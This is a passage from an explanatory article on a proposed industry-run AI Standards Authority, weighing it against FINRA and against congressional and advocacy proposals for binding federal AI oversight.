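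Stockbrokers' experience shows that a voluntary body can acquire legal powers later. Investment bankers wrote an industry code under a New Deal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. They kept a voluntary organisation going, and it became the NASD after Congress passed the 1938 law. Hassabis's plan would also start with voluntary participation and make it compulsory later. But in 1938 the SEC already existed and Congress was willing to legislate. The Standards Authority has no supervising agency and no timetable for getting one.

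### The objections

A July analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations said that a FINRA-style body under the SEC could be reasonable. It did not assess the later plan, which has no government oversight, but several of the problems it identified would be worse under that plan.

Their first concern was independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. An AI company that funds its own evaluator creates a similar conflict. They warn that FINRA's majority of public governors, which is meant to help, is open to "composition drift", in which the outside members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually stops putting the public first.

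Evaluators' access is a related problem, because AI companies currently grant it at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The Standards Authority could require members to guarantee access, but unless the law prevented it, a company could withdraw that access by leaving.

Security may be a harder problem, and FINRA has no comparable one. A body that can examine every leading lab's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and its tests could reveal abilities that governments would want to keep secret. If the Standards Authority gave all such findings to intelligence agencies, the public might learn little from it. But if it avoided testing for dangerous abilities, an adversary might discover them first.

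The paper also questions whether the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. Finally, it points out that the science is unsettled. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, and a certificate issued in March may be a poor guide to a system that its developer has updated by June. The unsettled science would be just as much of a problem for a government regulator.

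Other critics object to the companies in charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said the dispute was about who writes the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has his own interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes with these labs and had the lowest-scoring safety framework in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. But the present plan gives him no vote on rules that might one day apply to Cohere.

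Senator Bernie Sanders worries instead that the rules will be too weak. He wants "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", as quoted in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation without solving the problem.

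### What could Congress create instead?

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. In the earlier example, a developer that skipped a 30-day review would save $100 million and owe at least $30 million in fines for those 30 days. But the fines would continue until it complied, and it could not escape them by resigning.

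Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). OpenAI wanted Congress to write California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill into federal law, strengthen CAISI and then override the states. This would extend existing duties nationwide and give the government's testers more support. It would also stop advocates from seeking stricter laws in state legislatures, where they have had most of their success.

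*A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give the government more control. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards and could never lower them. It could also intervene in an emergency the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards would prevent the kind of retreat several companies have made from their own promises. But it could also leave the regulator stuck with a test that turned out to be useless, unless the law let it replace one test with another of equal strength.

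| | Standards Authority | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | OpenAI's blueprint | Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | Private, founded by three labs | Energy Department | A stronger CAISI | Federal regulator |
| Source of standards | The new body | A federal testing programme | Existing and pending state laws | The regulator |
| Binding? | Only on companies that agree | Yes | Yes, for the duties it takes from state laws | Yes |

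By early December 2026, Congress had not created any of these bodies. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, however, had asked the SEC to approve standards that would require companies to have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined each year, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Unlike the Standards Authority, an exchange already has a legal duty to enforce its rules, which a federal agency reviews. But a company that disliked the standards could presumably list its shares on a different exchange.

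### Choices that would decide whom it serves

The founders could still give the Standards Authority some of FINRA's strengths without waiting for Congress. Several choices would matter more than who becomes its chief executive.

The Council on Foreign Relations paper recommends separating the writing of standards from the testing of models. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards, which would give AI companies less control over what counts as safe. The companies would instead fund testing tools that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that develops AI benchmarks.

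A majority of public members would do little to limit the three labs' control if the labs chose those members and could decline to reappoint anyone who challenged them. Fixed terms and an outside appointments panel would help. Smaller and open-weight developers would need their own seats, since safety advocates would not necessarily represent their interests.

If only members see the incident reports, the Standards Authority will mostly duplicate the Forum's information-sharing agreement. A regulator could act on the reports if it received them, and advocates could use a public summary to compare companies. The summary would leave out details that would help an attacker.

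The founders could press members to obey the rules by publishing every finding that a member had broken one, even if they never imposed a fine. This would cost them very little to set up but could embarrass any of them, so whether they agree to it would be a good early test of the plan.

**What do members get in return?** Companies might reasonably ask regulators to accept a Standards Authority audit instead of requiring a second audit of the same work. But if they asked for certification to replace their duties under state law, advocates who agreed would give up rules that a state can enforce for rules that the companies could rewrite.
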